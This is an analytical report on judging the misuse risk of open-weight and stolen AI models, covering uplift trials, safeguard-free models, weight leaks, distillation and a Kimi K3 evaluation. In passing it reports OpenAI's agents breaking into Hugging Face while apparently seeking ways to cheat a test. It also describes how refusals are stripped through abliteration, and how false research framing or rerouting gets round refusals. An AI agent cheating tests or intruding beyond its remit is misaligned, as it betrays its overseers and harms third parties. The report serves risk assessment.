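RAND ran the largest of the recent hacking trials for Britain's AISI. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) assigned 157 people to work with or without closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of connected steps. Most of the effects were not significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains. On the easiest chain, the models raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Half of the people with models met refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. Someone using an open-weight model with its refusals removed would not face that delay.

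These findings went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), four of the same researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. With simple instructions, it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had been given eight hours. The retest did not assign people to groups, so it was not a trial, but it shows that a trial of chatbots can badly understate what an agent lets a novice do. In mid-2026, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, so the finding probably applied to downloadable models soon after the retest.

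*Script Kiddie Uplift*, named after the slang for attackers who run tools they don't understand, measured partial progress instead. In 101 attempts at eight tasks by 38 novices, those with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet. The confidence interval was 0.16 to 1.71, so the gain is probably real but could be very small.

### What a model supplies

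Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, published a pilot in July 2026 that graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. Each request got one answer, and the testers used no tricks to get around refusals. Around a third of the answers gave real assistance.

In the pilot, the testers also addressed the objection that everything is already on the internet. They had an AI agent run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person would find in a comparable time, and graded the model's answer against those results. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about weapons of mass destruction or explosives that went beyond public information. Nine gave accurate content that someone could act on.

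A model was included in the fifteen if at least one of its answers went beyond public information, so the count shows that many models sometimes supply such material but gives little indication of how often. A model that answered 40 questions of this kind and went beyond public information only 2% of the time would still have had a 55% chance of being included.

Two of the models, which other people had stripped of their safeguards, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Changing the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42% across the pilot, so a user who lies can get some of the same help from a model that still has its safeguards.

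These measurements cover only content, whereas a trial measures whether people succeed, which also requires them to understand the content, notice its mistakes and put it into practice. The results of the pilot and the Active Site trial can therefore both be correct. A novice may fail even when a model writes something that no search would find, and a model can also help someone succeed by explaining public information clearly.

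### From a trial to an open-weight release

Someone with a private copy of a model can work on a problem for a year, retry after every failure and train the model further on the subject. Active Site's participants had 39 four-hour sessions and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. Extra attempts can change the uplift considerably. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time without the model and 10% with it, the uplift is 5 percentage points. After ten independent attempts, the chances of at least one success are 40% and 65%, so the uplift is 25 points. Real attempts are not independent, since people repeat their mistakes, but a trial with a short deadline can still miss much of the effect.

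Other conditions shift the estimate in the opposite direction. Active Site gave participants an equipped laboratory, materials, four hours of training in using AI, and pay. Hong and colleagues stress that participants never had to obtain materials or set up a lab, so the results don't show that a novice could do the whole job alone. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

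The most obvious problem with Active Site's study is the age of its models. Participants used the best closed models of mid-2025, which open-weight models have since matched on general tests. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, which 2026 models give less often. The null result is therefore partly due to an obstacle that has since shrunk.

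METR's post proposes running a large trial about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model in between. According to the post, this approach suits only releases that a developer can still correct after a bad result. Open-weight models tend to match closed ones some months later, so one way around this limit is to test a strong closed model with its safeguards off, as an early trial of the open-weight models that follow.

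Results for novices also don't always hold for experts or organised groups. In OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4, 50 experts gained an average of 0.88 points out of ten for accuracy and 50 students gained 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In RAND's hacking trial, novices appeared to gain more than experts. Experts may gain more when a task is too hard for novices even with help, and less when they can already do it without help.

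Anthropic assessed its closed model Claude Mythos Preview by testing 33 biologists with PhD-level training on a virology task and a catastrophic scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. *Section 2*, an online digest of the company's safety evaluations, reports that participants using the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures in the virology task, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete protocol.

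Anthropic has since made a stronger claim about a later model, Mythos 5, judging that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding would apply to anyone who stole the weights. In an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR asked the company to scale up its trials with people. METR's post makes a similar point about the whole field. Trials with expert teams are harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define, but they are needed for the threats that matter most.

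### Materials, skill and motive

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, points out in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that making a dangerous virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. People can't learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed. An attacker also needs materials, a place to work and the wish to kill. Some researchers add that terrorists have usually preferred cheap and simple methods. On this view, the Active Site result is unsurprising.

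The sceptics' argument is strongest if one of these obstacles is absolute. If none is, lowering any of them still helps attackers. Suppose that among people who want to carry out an attack, 20% can get the materials, 10% can get correct instructions and 5% have the manual skill. If these are independent, 0.1% have all three. A model that raises the second figure from 10% to 40% raises the total to 0.4%, even if materials and skill are unchanged. The chance is still small, as the sceptics say, but it has quadrupled.

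Skill may also be less of an obstacle than sceptics assume. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, but 55% of Active Site's internet-only group managed it. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that bad advice held the model group back, as well as a lack of hands-on experience. Anthropic argues that, unlike a website, a sufficiently advanced model can help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. But both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people learn some lab skills better by watching.

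Materials are a stronger obstacle in biology, partly because companies that sell DNA can screen orders. That protection may also weaken. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests, AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments and evading such screening, though it also lists limited hands-on skill as a significant barrier for non-experts.

Motive is the hardest obstacle to study, since trials pay their participants. In RAND's trial, the models helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, and the researchers suggest this early help gave them some mix of basic skill and the motivation to continue. If motivation can change this way, people who would have given up at the first difficulty may carry on, and an assessor who counts only today's committed attackers would miss them.

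The sceptics' case is much weaker for hacking, where the attacker needs a computer and an internet connection, and an AI agent can supply most of the skill. Tech Against Terrorism also argues that the point about simple methods supports the opposite conclusion, because a model with its safeguards removed is cheap and easy to use on a private machine, where no company monitors it.

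## What can be observed after a release

A trial can only predict how much a model will help people. Once the weights are public, an assessor can also look for evidence of what people do with them. Each kind of evidence covers a different stage between the posting of the weights and any harm, and the kinds that are easiest to count usually cover the stages furthest from the harm.

| Trace | Good evidence of | Main weakness |
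|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Interest, compared with similar models on the same site | One download can serve thousands of users or none |
| Derivative models | How easily people can get a modified version | One person can upload hundreds |
| Hosting offers | Access for people without hardware | Hosts rarely publish who their customers are |
| Exposed servers | People running models themselves | A scan misses every machine behind a firewall |
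| Criminal forum advertisements | Demand among criminals | Sellers exaggerate, and may lie about which model they use |
| Threat-intelligence reports | Actual misuse, often in detail | Companies mostly see misuse of their own services |
| Prosecutions | Harm that investigators have looked into closely | They come months or years late, and there are few of them |

### Counting modified models

The most widely quoted figure is the number of models that no longer refuse requests. People often make these by *abliteration*, which finds the pattern of internal activity that leads a model to refuse and edits the weights to suppress it. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. By the autumn, CBS News found more than 8,000.

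These figures show that abliterated models are easy to get. They don't measure harm, or even use, because they count pages on a website. Part of the tenfold rise also reflects the growth of Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 700,000 language models on the site in June 2024, and *modelDNA* (2026) reports 2.9 million models in July 2026. If the two totals are roughly comparable, the site grew about fourfold, and the share of abliterated models grew about two and a half times.

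Many of the pages are also copies of one another. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face by keyword and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the results. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, the searches found 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one uploader's 192 originals. The copies add no new abilities, but they are easier to run on a home computer.

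The originals have multiplied too, mainly because they became easier to make. In late 2025 a programmer released Heretic, a free tool that removes a model's refusals with a single command. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of people making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. This is good evidence that removing safeguards no longer takes much skill, but we can infer less from it about skilled criminals, who could already remove them.

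Similar counts from different researchers can measure different things. Lin and colleagues, whose definition of "uncensored" includes models that never had safeguards, found 11,598 such models by August 2025. That is close to 10a Labs' total for originals and copies combined. The most popular model in Lin and colleagues' count, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million downloads. Developers build on this base model for many purposes, so most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with crime.

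Assessors looking for the derivatives of a particular model will miss some, because many uploaders don't name the model they started from. *modelDNA* cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. If 1,000 models named Kimi K3 as their parent and 60% of its descendants named none, it would have 2,500 descendants in total. That is a rough upper estimate, because some models with no listed parent are originals.

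*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees across 1.86 million models. Judging by their descriptions and metadata, models retrained from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent. Derivatives therefore drift quickly, and in similar directions, so tests of the original model may not describe its descendants well. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of Hugging Face downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. An assessor who tests only the original and its direct descendants would miss these models.

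### Signs of use

Software built on a model is better evidence of use than the model's page. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use, recommend or default to a model without safeguards. GPT-5 classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. No person checked these labels, so the 25% is a rough figure.

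The timing of these projects is more informative. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before Heretic multiplied the supply of models, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs a model with one command. 10a Labs concludes that use depends more on how easy a model is to install than on how many models there are. If that is right, an assessor should give more weight to whether a popular installer offers a model than to how many derivatives the model has.

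Some companies sell access to models without safeguards. Venice.ai commissioned a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. Other people posted 73 copies of it on Hugging Face, and 77 GitHub projects use either the model or Venice.ai's service. Paying customers are even stronger evidence of use. Lin and colleagues report that Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

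Researchers can also scan the internet for computers that are running models. Ollama, a program for running models, has no built-in password check, so anyone can use a model on a carelessly set up server. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, searched for such servers daily for a year and found 152,137 different addresses. Only 16,059 of them responded on the last day, and 26.4% appeared on just one day. The year's total therefore overstates the number of servers running at any one time more than ninefold.

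The most common model on these servers was smollm2:135m, which has 135 million weights, about a twenty-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. A model that small could hardly help anyone do something dangerous. The scan also missed every properly set up server, probably including those of careful criminals. Exposed servers are still a concern because a stranger can send requests to one for free, and any trail may lead to the server's owner.

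### Whether the model mattered in known misuse

Few published cases of misuse contain enough detail to tell whether the people involved could have managed without the model.

The clearest cases involve images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The model plainly matters here, because an offender with a private copy avoids a closed service's filters and reporting. The images are also harmful in themselves, so offenders need no further skill or materials to cause harm.

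There is less evidence about hacking and fraud. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings on three underground forums about models without safeguards. Experienced users there taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT, two commercial chatbots for criminals. WXXI News reports that on another forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted AI to make scam calls. These posts are evidence that criminals want open-weight models and save money with them, but they don't identify any victims. One GitHub user offers a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both built on an older open-weight model. 10a Labs describes such tools as conventional applications with a malicious set-up. The two tools have 201 and 25 GitHub stars, but stars show little about whether anyone has used them in an attack.

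Two weapons cases were discovered only because the people involved also used a closed model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Russia-based freelancers who used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. In their design, a small language model on board would control when a drone attacked, observed or turned back. Anthropic does not name that model, but it was very probably open-weight, since its weights had to be on the drone. This mattered because a closed model would have needed a connection that an enemy could jam. The group had tested the system in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards.

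In the other case, a China-based researcher built software for planning attacks on air defences, with default targets in Taiwan. The researcher ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude and connected it to the software. Claude did much of the work through 12 versions of the software, so the self-hosted model may have added little by then. It could become more important after the ban, since Anthropic can't cut off access to it.

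The best-known count is in Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), which reports more than 30 public cases of AI acting as an operational assistant in terrorism, extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. Tech Against Terrorism does not say how many involved open-weight models, so the total can't show that even one did. The count also doesn't establish that AI caused the deaths, since some of the attackers might have carried out their attacks without it.

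The attacks that other sources describe mostly involve closed services. ASIS International reports that the man behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman in the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Small Wars Journal finds that plotters increasingly turn to freely available AI products, and for most people the easiest free product to use is a chatbot on a website. The closest these sources come to an open-weight case is a boast in a pro-ISIS chat room, reported by WXXI News, in which someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how to blow up a building.

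Two named cases are too few to conclude that attackers avoid open-weight models. Even if 30% of attackers used them, there would be a 49% chance (0.7²) that neither of these two had. Organised groups may also behave differently from lone attackers. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, cites findings that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for propaganda, attack planning and weapons troubleshooting.

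### What a closed provider can see

Anthropic's biology cases show how much a provider can learn from its own records. In May 2026 an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. The resulting investigation uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments, but it does not assert that the scientists intended harm.

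Even here, the provider could see only part of the activity. The platform used a service that kept no record of requests, and its operator regained access within days. The operator also changed the software so that biology requests that Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other developers. Anthropic could see that it was losing this traffic, but not how the other models responded.

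Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 for violations of every kind, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI for attack tools such as malware. Anthropic scores banned hackers partly on how much the model contributed to the harm, which it can judge because it has their activity on its own service. No one can publish a comparable count for private copies of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

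### Why missing reports prove little

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking it equally likely that five groups seriously misused a model last year and that nobody did. Suppose also that a case involving a closed model has a 40% chance of becoming public, and one involving a private copy of an open-weight model has a 4% chance. These rates are invented. If no false reports appear, and cases become public independently of one another, Bayes' rule gives

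P(misuse given no reports) = 0.5 × (1 − d)⁵ ÷ [0.5 × (1 − d)⁵ + 0.5]

where d is the chance that a case becomes public.

| | Closed model | Private open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one case becomes public (invented) | 40% | 4% |
| Chance of no reports if there were five cases | 8% | 82% |
| Probability of misuse before looking | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of misuse after a year without reports | 7% | 45% |

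A year without reports is strong evidence that the closed model was not misused, but very weak evidence of this for the open-weight model. At the same rates, it would take six cases of misuse of the closed model, but 74 of the open-weight model, to make the chance of seeing no reports less than 5%.

The rates also distort comparisons between the two. If each model had 100 cases of misuse, the public would hear of about 40 involving the closed one and 4 involving the open-weight one. We would therefore expect closed models to dominate a list of incidents even if misuse were equal.

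A low detection rate does not justify assuming the worst. In the example, the absence of reports still lowered the probability slightly. The rate also varies by type of harm. After a bombing or a shooting, police can search the attacker's devices and may find a model. Abusive images circulate, so investigators can study them. A well-hidden network intrusion or a failed attempt to grow a virus may leave nothing that outsiders would connect with AI. An assessor should therefore estimate a separate rate for each harm, and could raise some of these rates by asking police forces to record which models they find on seized computers.

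### Defensive use in the Hugging Face incident

An attacker's model can be hard to identify even when the victim has good records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face could not yet tell whether the agents were running on a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI supplied the answer, because its security team had noticed unusual activity by models looking for ways to cheat in a test. If the agents had been running on a privately run open-weight model, no developer would have had records to check. Assessors should put attacks by unidentified models in a separate category.

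The same incident is the best-documented case of open weights helping a defender. Closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused to help with much of the investigation, so Hugging Face ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The model helped it reconstruct the timeline, find which passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data, including the credentials in it, never left the company.

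As with misuse, the model's effect depends on what Hugging Face would have done without it. The company could have used an older open-weight model, since GLM-5.2 was only about a month old, or asked a closed provider for special access. Nobody has tested whether an older model would have been good enough, and approval could have taken too long. The incident is therefore strong evidence for the value of having some capable open-weight model, but weaker evidence for GLM-5.2 in particular. Hugging Face makes its money from open models, but it says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on closed ones. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack.

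Models without refusals also have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that they can help catch criminals and support security research. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said police might use one to simulate possible attacks. Most such work is as private as the misuse, and Hugging Face's account is available because the company chose to publish it. An assessor who raises the count of known misuse cases to allow for hidden ones should do the same for benefits.

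## Assessing a leak or theft

When a developer publishes a model, an assessor can download the same file as everyone else, but this may be impossible after a leak or theft. The developer may not know who has the weights or whether the copy is complete. The model may be stronger than any public model, leaving no similar open-weight model to compare it with. Perhaps nobody outside the company has tested it. The assessor must still estimate the same six quantities, with less evidence and usually in a hurry.

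### Llama and Miqu

Meta announced Llama, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights only to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a peer-to-peer download on the message board 4chan, according to Future Timeline's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. *Runaway LLaMA* describes the download as the entire package. At two bytes per weight, the four models take up about 236 gigabytes in total, and the smallest takes up 14. CyberScoop reported that a user asked Meta on its GitHub page to add the download link.

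Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible. It was probably someone Meta had approved, since Meta was already sending those people the files.

Meta responded with takedown notices. Hugging Face removed the copies Meta complained about, and GitHub removed a script that downloaded the files from another site. But the peer-to-peer copies had no host to receive a notice, and people who already had the files kept them.

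Modified versions followed within days. On 13 March, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest Llama that they had retrained for less than $600 on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. At the end of the month, a group from several universities announced Vicuna. To respect Meta's licence, the group at first published only the differences between its weights and Llama's, so users needed a copy of Llama to run Vicuna, and the leak had made copies available to people Meta had never approved.

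The Stanford researchers didn't need the leak, so it mostly affected hobbyists and anyone Meta would have turned down. It gave them a head start of about four and a half months, until Meta published Llama 2 for general use on 18 July. That estimate is too low if the leaked model's popularity helped persuade Meta to open its successor. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned at the time of "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", but there appears to be no good measurement of how much Llama contributed to either.

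The Miqu leak began in January 2024, when a user called miqudev posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face. An anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder. Many people guessed that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, VentureBeat reported.

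Mistral had made that model by retraining Llama 2, which anyone could already download. In informal tests by users, it still matched or beat Mistral's strongest open-weight model on most measures, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to what its leak adds, which is better judged by comparing the model with what the public had that week.

The leaked copy was also compressed, which reduced its precision. In the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, users asked Mensch to publish the full 16-bit version, and one guessed that miqudev had only the compressed files. Software can convert compressed files to the larger format that training programs expect, but it can't restore the lost precision.

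### What has happened since

No leading AI company appears to have confirmed a leak or theft of its weights in 2025 or 2026. One incident from March 2026 could easily be mistaken for a weight leak. Fortune (2026) obtained a draft announcement of an unreleased Anthropic model, which revealed that the model existed and that the company thought it posed significant cybersecurity risks. The leak did not let anyone run the model.

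It is less clear whether the second incident exposed model weights. Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed two October break-ins. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the intruders reached billing records and "datasets and other AI-related data". That description could include weights but doesn't mention them, so an assessor would have to ask the company.

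The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. RAND (2024) interviewed national security experts for its report on securing model weights, and many of them said that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

### Who could obtain the weights

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND report, keeps the same classes. RAND pairs each class with a security level that should stop it, so a company at level 3 can probably stop the first three classes. The last column applies that rule to developers today.

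| Class | Resources for one operation | Typical members | What they could probably obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | Little beyond copies that others have posted or left unprotected |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers | Weights from a developer with only basic security |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders, who have less money but more access | Weights from a developer at level 2 or below |
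| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups | Weights from a developer at level 3 |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | Weights from any developer |

Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at about security level 3, close to the assessments reported in December 2026. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first set of requirements for level 5, but a company still has to implement them.

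RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year. If a state aimed ten of them at AI companies and each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%. The 10% is hypothetical, but even when each attempt has a low chance of success, the overall chance rises quickly for an attacker who can keep trying.

The attacker classes rank the ability to steal a model, not the ability to use it. An insider may be able to copy the weights but have no computer that can run them. A developer's security level applies only to the copies the developer holds. Miqu leaked through a customer, so Mistral's own security made no difference.

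### Five questions in order

The answer to each question narrows the next, so it helps to take them in this order.

1. *What was taken?* Complete weights give the holder a working model at once. RAND notes that a thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though a thief without them could sell it. The version matters too. A raw model, straight from its first stage of training, is harder to use but has no refusals to remove. An internal test version with its refusals already trained away would save an attacker that work.

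2. *Who has it?* The developer's access records may narrow the list of suspects. If each customer's copy carries a different watermark, the mark can show whose copy leaked, unless someone has altered the weights enough to erase it. But the person who leaked a file may not be the person who now holds it.

3. *Can they run it?* This depends on the model's size and the holder's money. A stolen model is harder to use than a published one of the same size, because reputable hosting companies are unlikely to offer it openly. People without hardware would have to find a host willing to take the legal risk or rent a server themselves.

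4. *Will they pass it on?* A spy agency loses its advantage by sharing, while a criminal may want to sell the same file many times. Suppose a thief sells to five buyers, each with a 20% chance of reselling or posting it within a year. The chance that at least one does so is 67%.

5. *What did the developer's own tests find?* These may be the only evidence of worst-case capability, so an assessor has to ask whether the testers removed the safeguards and retrained the model. If they didn't, the scores are only a lower bound. A report written before the leak deserves more trust than a statement made afterwards, when the company has a reason to play down the danger. The developer still has the model, so it can also let an outside tester such as AISI examine the stolen version. It shouldn't assume that this work already exists, since Paskov and colleagues found that testing suited to open weights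 is rare even for planned releases.

An assessor often has to act before all five questions are answered. If the developer can't yet tell whether the thief got every file, it is safer to assume the copy is complete. If the holder is unknown, the assessor can assign probabilities to the candidates instead of picking one.

### A state's private copy and a public posting

The same file does different kinds of damage depending on who ends up with it.

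| | A state that keeps its copy | A public posting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Perhaps a few hundred, whom the state selects | Anyone who can run the model or find someone who will |
| Onward spread | Unlikely in any one year, but an insider or a rival state could copy it again | Already under way |
| Likely targets | Governments, companies and dissidents that interest the state | Almost anyone |
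| What outsiders can learn | Possibly nothing | A great deal, because testers can download the weights too |

Suppose a developer discovers a theft, and its investigators think there is a 60% chance that a state is responsible, a 30% chance that it was a criminal group and a 10% chance that it was an angry employee. Suppose the chances that each would post the weights within six months are 3%, 40% and 90%. All these figures are invented. The overall chance of a posting is

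0.6 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.228, or about 23%

If six months pass and nobody posts the weights, the probability that a state has them rises from 60% to 75% under Bayes' rule, and the probability that the employee has them falls from 10% to about 1%. Misuse by ordinary criminals becomes less likely, but the risk to the targets of a hostile intelligence service increases.

The six months also matter because open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months in hacking ability, so a stolen model posted after that may add little to what criminals can already download. Onward spread is therefore most dangerous in the early months, unless the stolen model is so far ahead that open-weight developers can't soon match it.

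How much a state gains from stealing a model depends on what it could do without the theft. If its own companies are six months behind the stolen model, the theft gives it about a six-month lead over its own best work, and it has to steal again to keep that lead. A state with no strong AI industry gains far more. In both cases, the gain can be serious even if no criminal gets the model, so counting users would badly understate the impact.

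### Copying part of a model through its answers

A developer can acquire some of a closed model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers. Alpaca was trained this way at low cost. Distillation transfers only what the answers reveal, and the developer needs a capable model to train. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including those nobody thought to ask about.

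In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allege that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies say Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) connects Z.ai's distillation to its models' reasoning abilities.

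The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list gpt-oss-20b as a source for Moonshot, though anyone may download that open-weight model. Neither point refutes the accusation, but both are reasons not to treat the lists as precise.

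China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. A spokesperson called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said American developers extensively distil Chinese models, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry is right that Chinese companies aren't the only ones that distil other developers' models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on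 OpenAI's output.

Most of that dispute is about whether the practice is fair, but an assessor needs to know how much capability it transferred, which can't be determined from the published figures. Anthropic alleged in June 2026 that about 25,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Alibaba had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over six weeks. Business Standard reports that Alibaba has denied this. The alleged total would be about 27 exchanges per account per day. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the answers would total 28.8 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.

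Volume is a poor guide to effect, so even this small share could matter. Alpaca's 52,000 examples were enough to turn a model that continued text into one that followed instructions. A large count can also overstate the effect, because some of the traffic may be ordinary work. The agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its internal programming.

A proper measurement of distillation's effect would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with another model's answers and one without. Epoch AI's scores for Qwen2.5 32B before and after DeepSeek trained it on R1's output come close to this comparison, and anyone can test both versions. Outsiders have no version of Kimi K3 trained without Claude's answers, and Moonshot has little reason to make one and publish the result. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* concludes that outsiders don't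 know how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity.

A strong score doesn't prove that a model was improperly copied either. The research firm IDC, cited by Business Standard, argues that treating good performance as such proof would let developers of closed models claim ownership of general technical progress.

For a model that is already public, the assessor doesn't need to know the share due to distillation, because what people can do with Kimi K3 doesn't depend on how Moonshot trained it. But the share matters for forecasts. Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by four months with distillation and would trail by eight without it. Offering a closed model to the public would then bring its open-weight equivalent forward by four months, even if its weights were never leaked or stolen. A state with stolen weights could speed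 this up further by using the model to train a smaller one, with no provider watching for suspicious accounts. If it then published the smaller model, some of the stolen model's ability would spread without revealing the theft.

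## A worked assessment of one release

Kimi K3 is a useful test case because outsiders examined it both before and after Moonshot published its weights on 27 July 2026. An assessor can settle two of the six quantities quickly, because anyone can get the weights, and anyone without the hardware to run them can rent a server or pay a hosting company. It is harder to assess what K3 can do at worst, how much of that was new, how much it helps people, and for how long.

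### The British and American hacking tests

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint evaluation of K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, and updated it on 12 August. They tested K3 on ExploitBench, which contains 41 Chrome flaws, and on the 32-step simulated network attack. They had already run both tests on GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

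| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that led to full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

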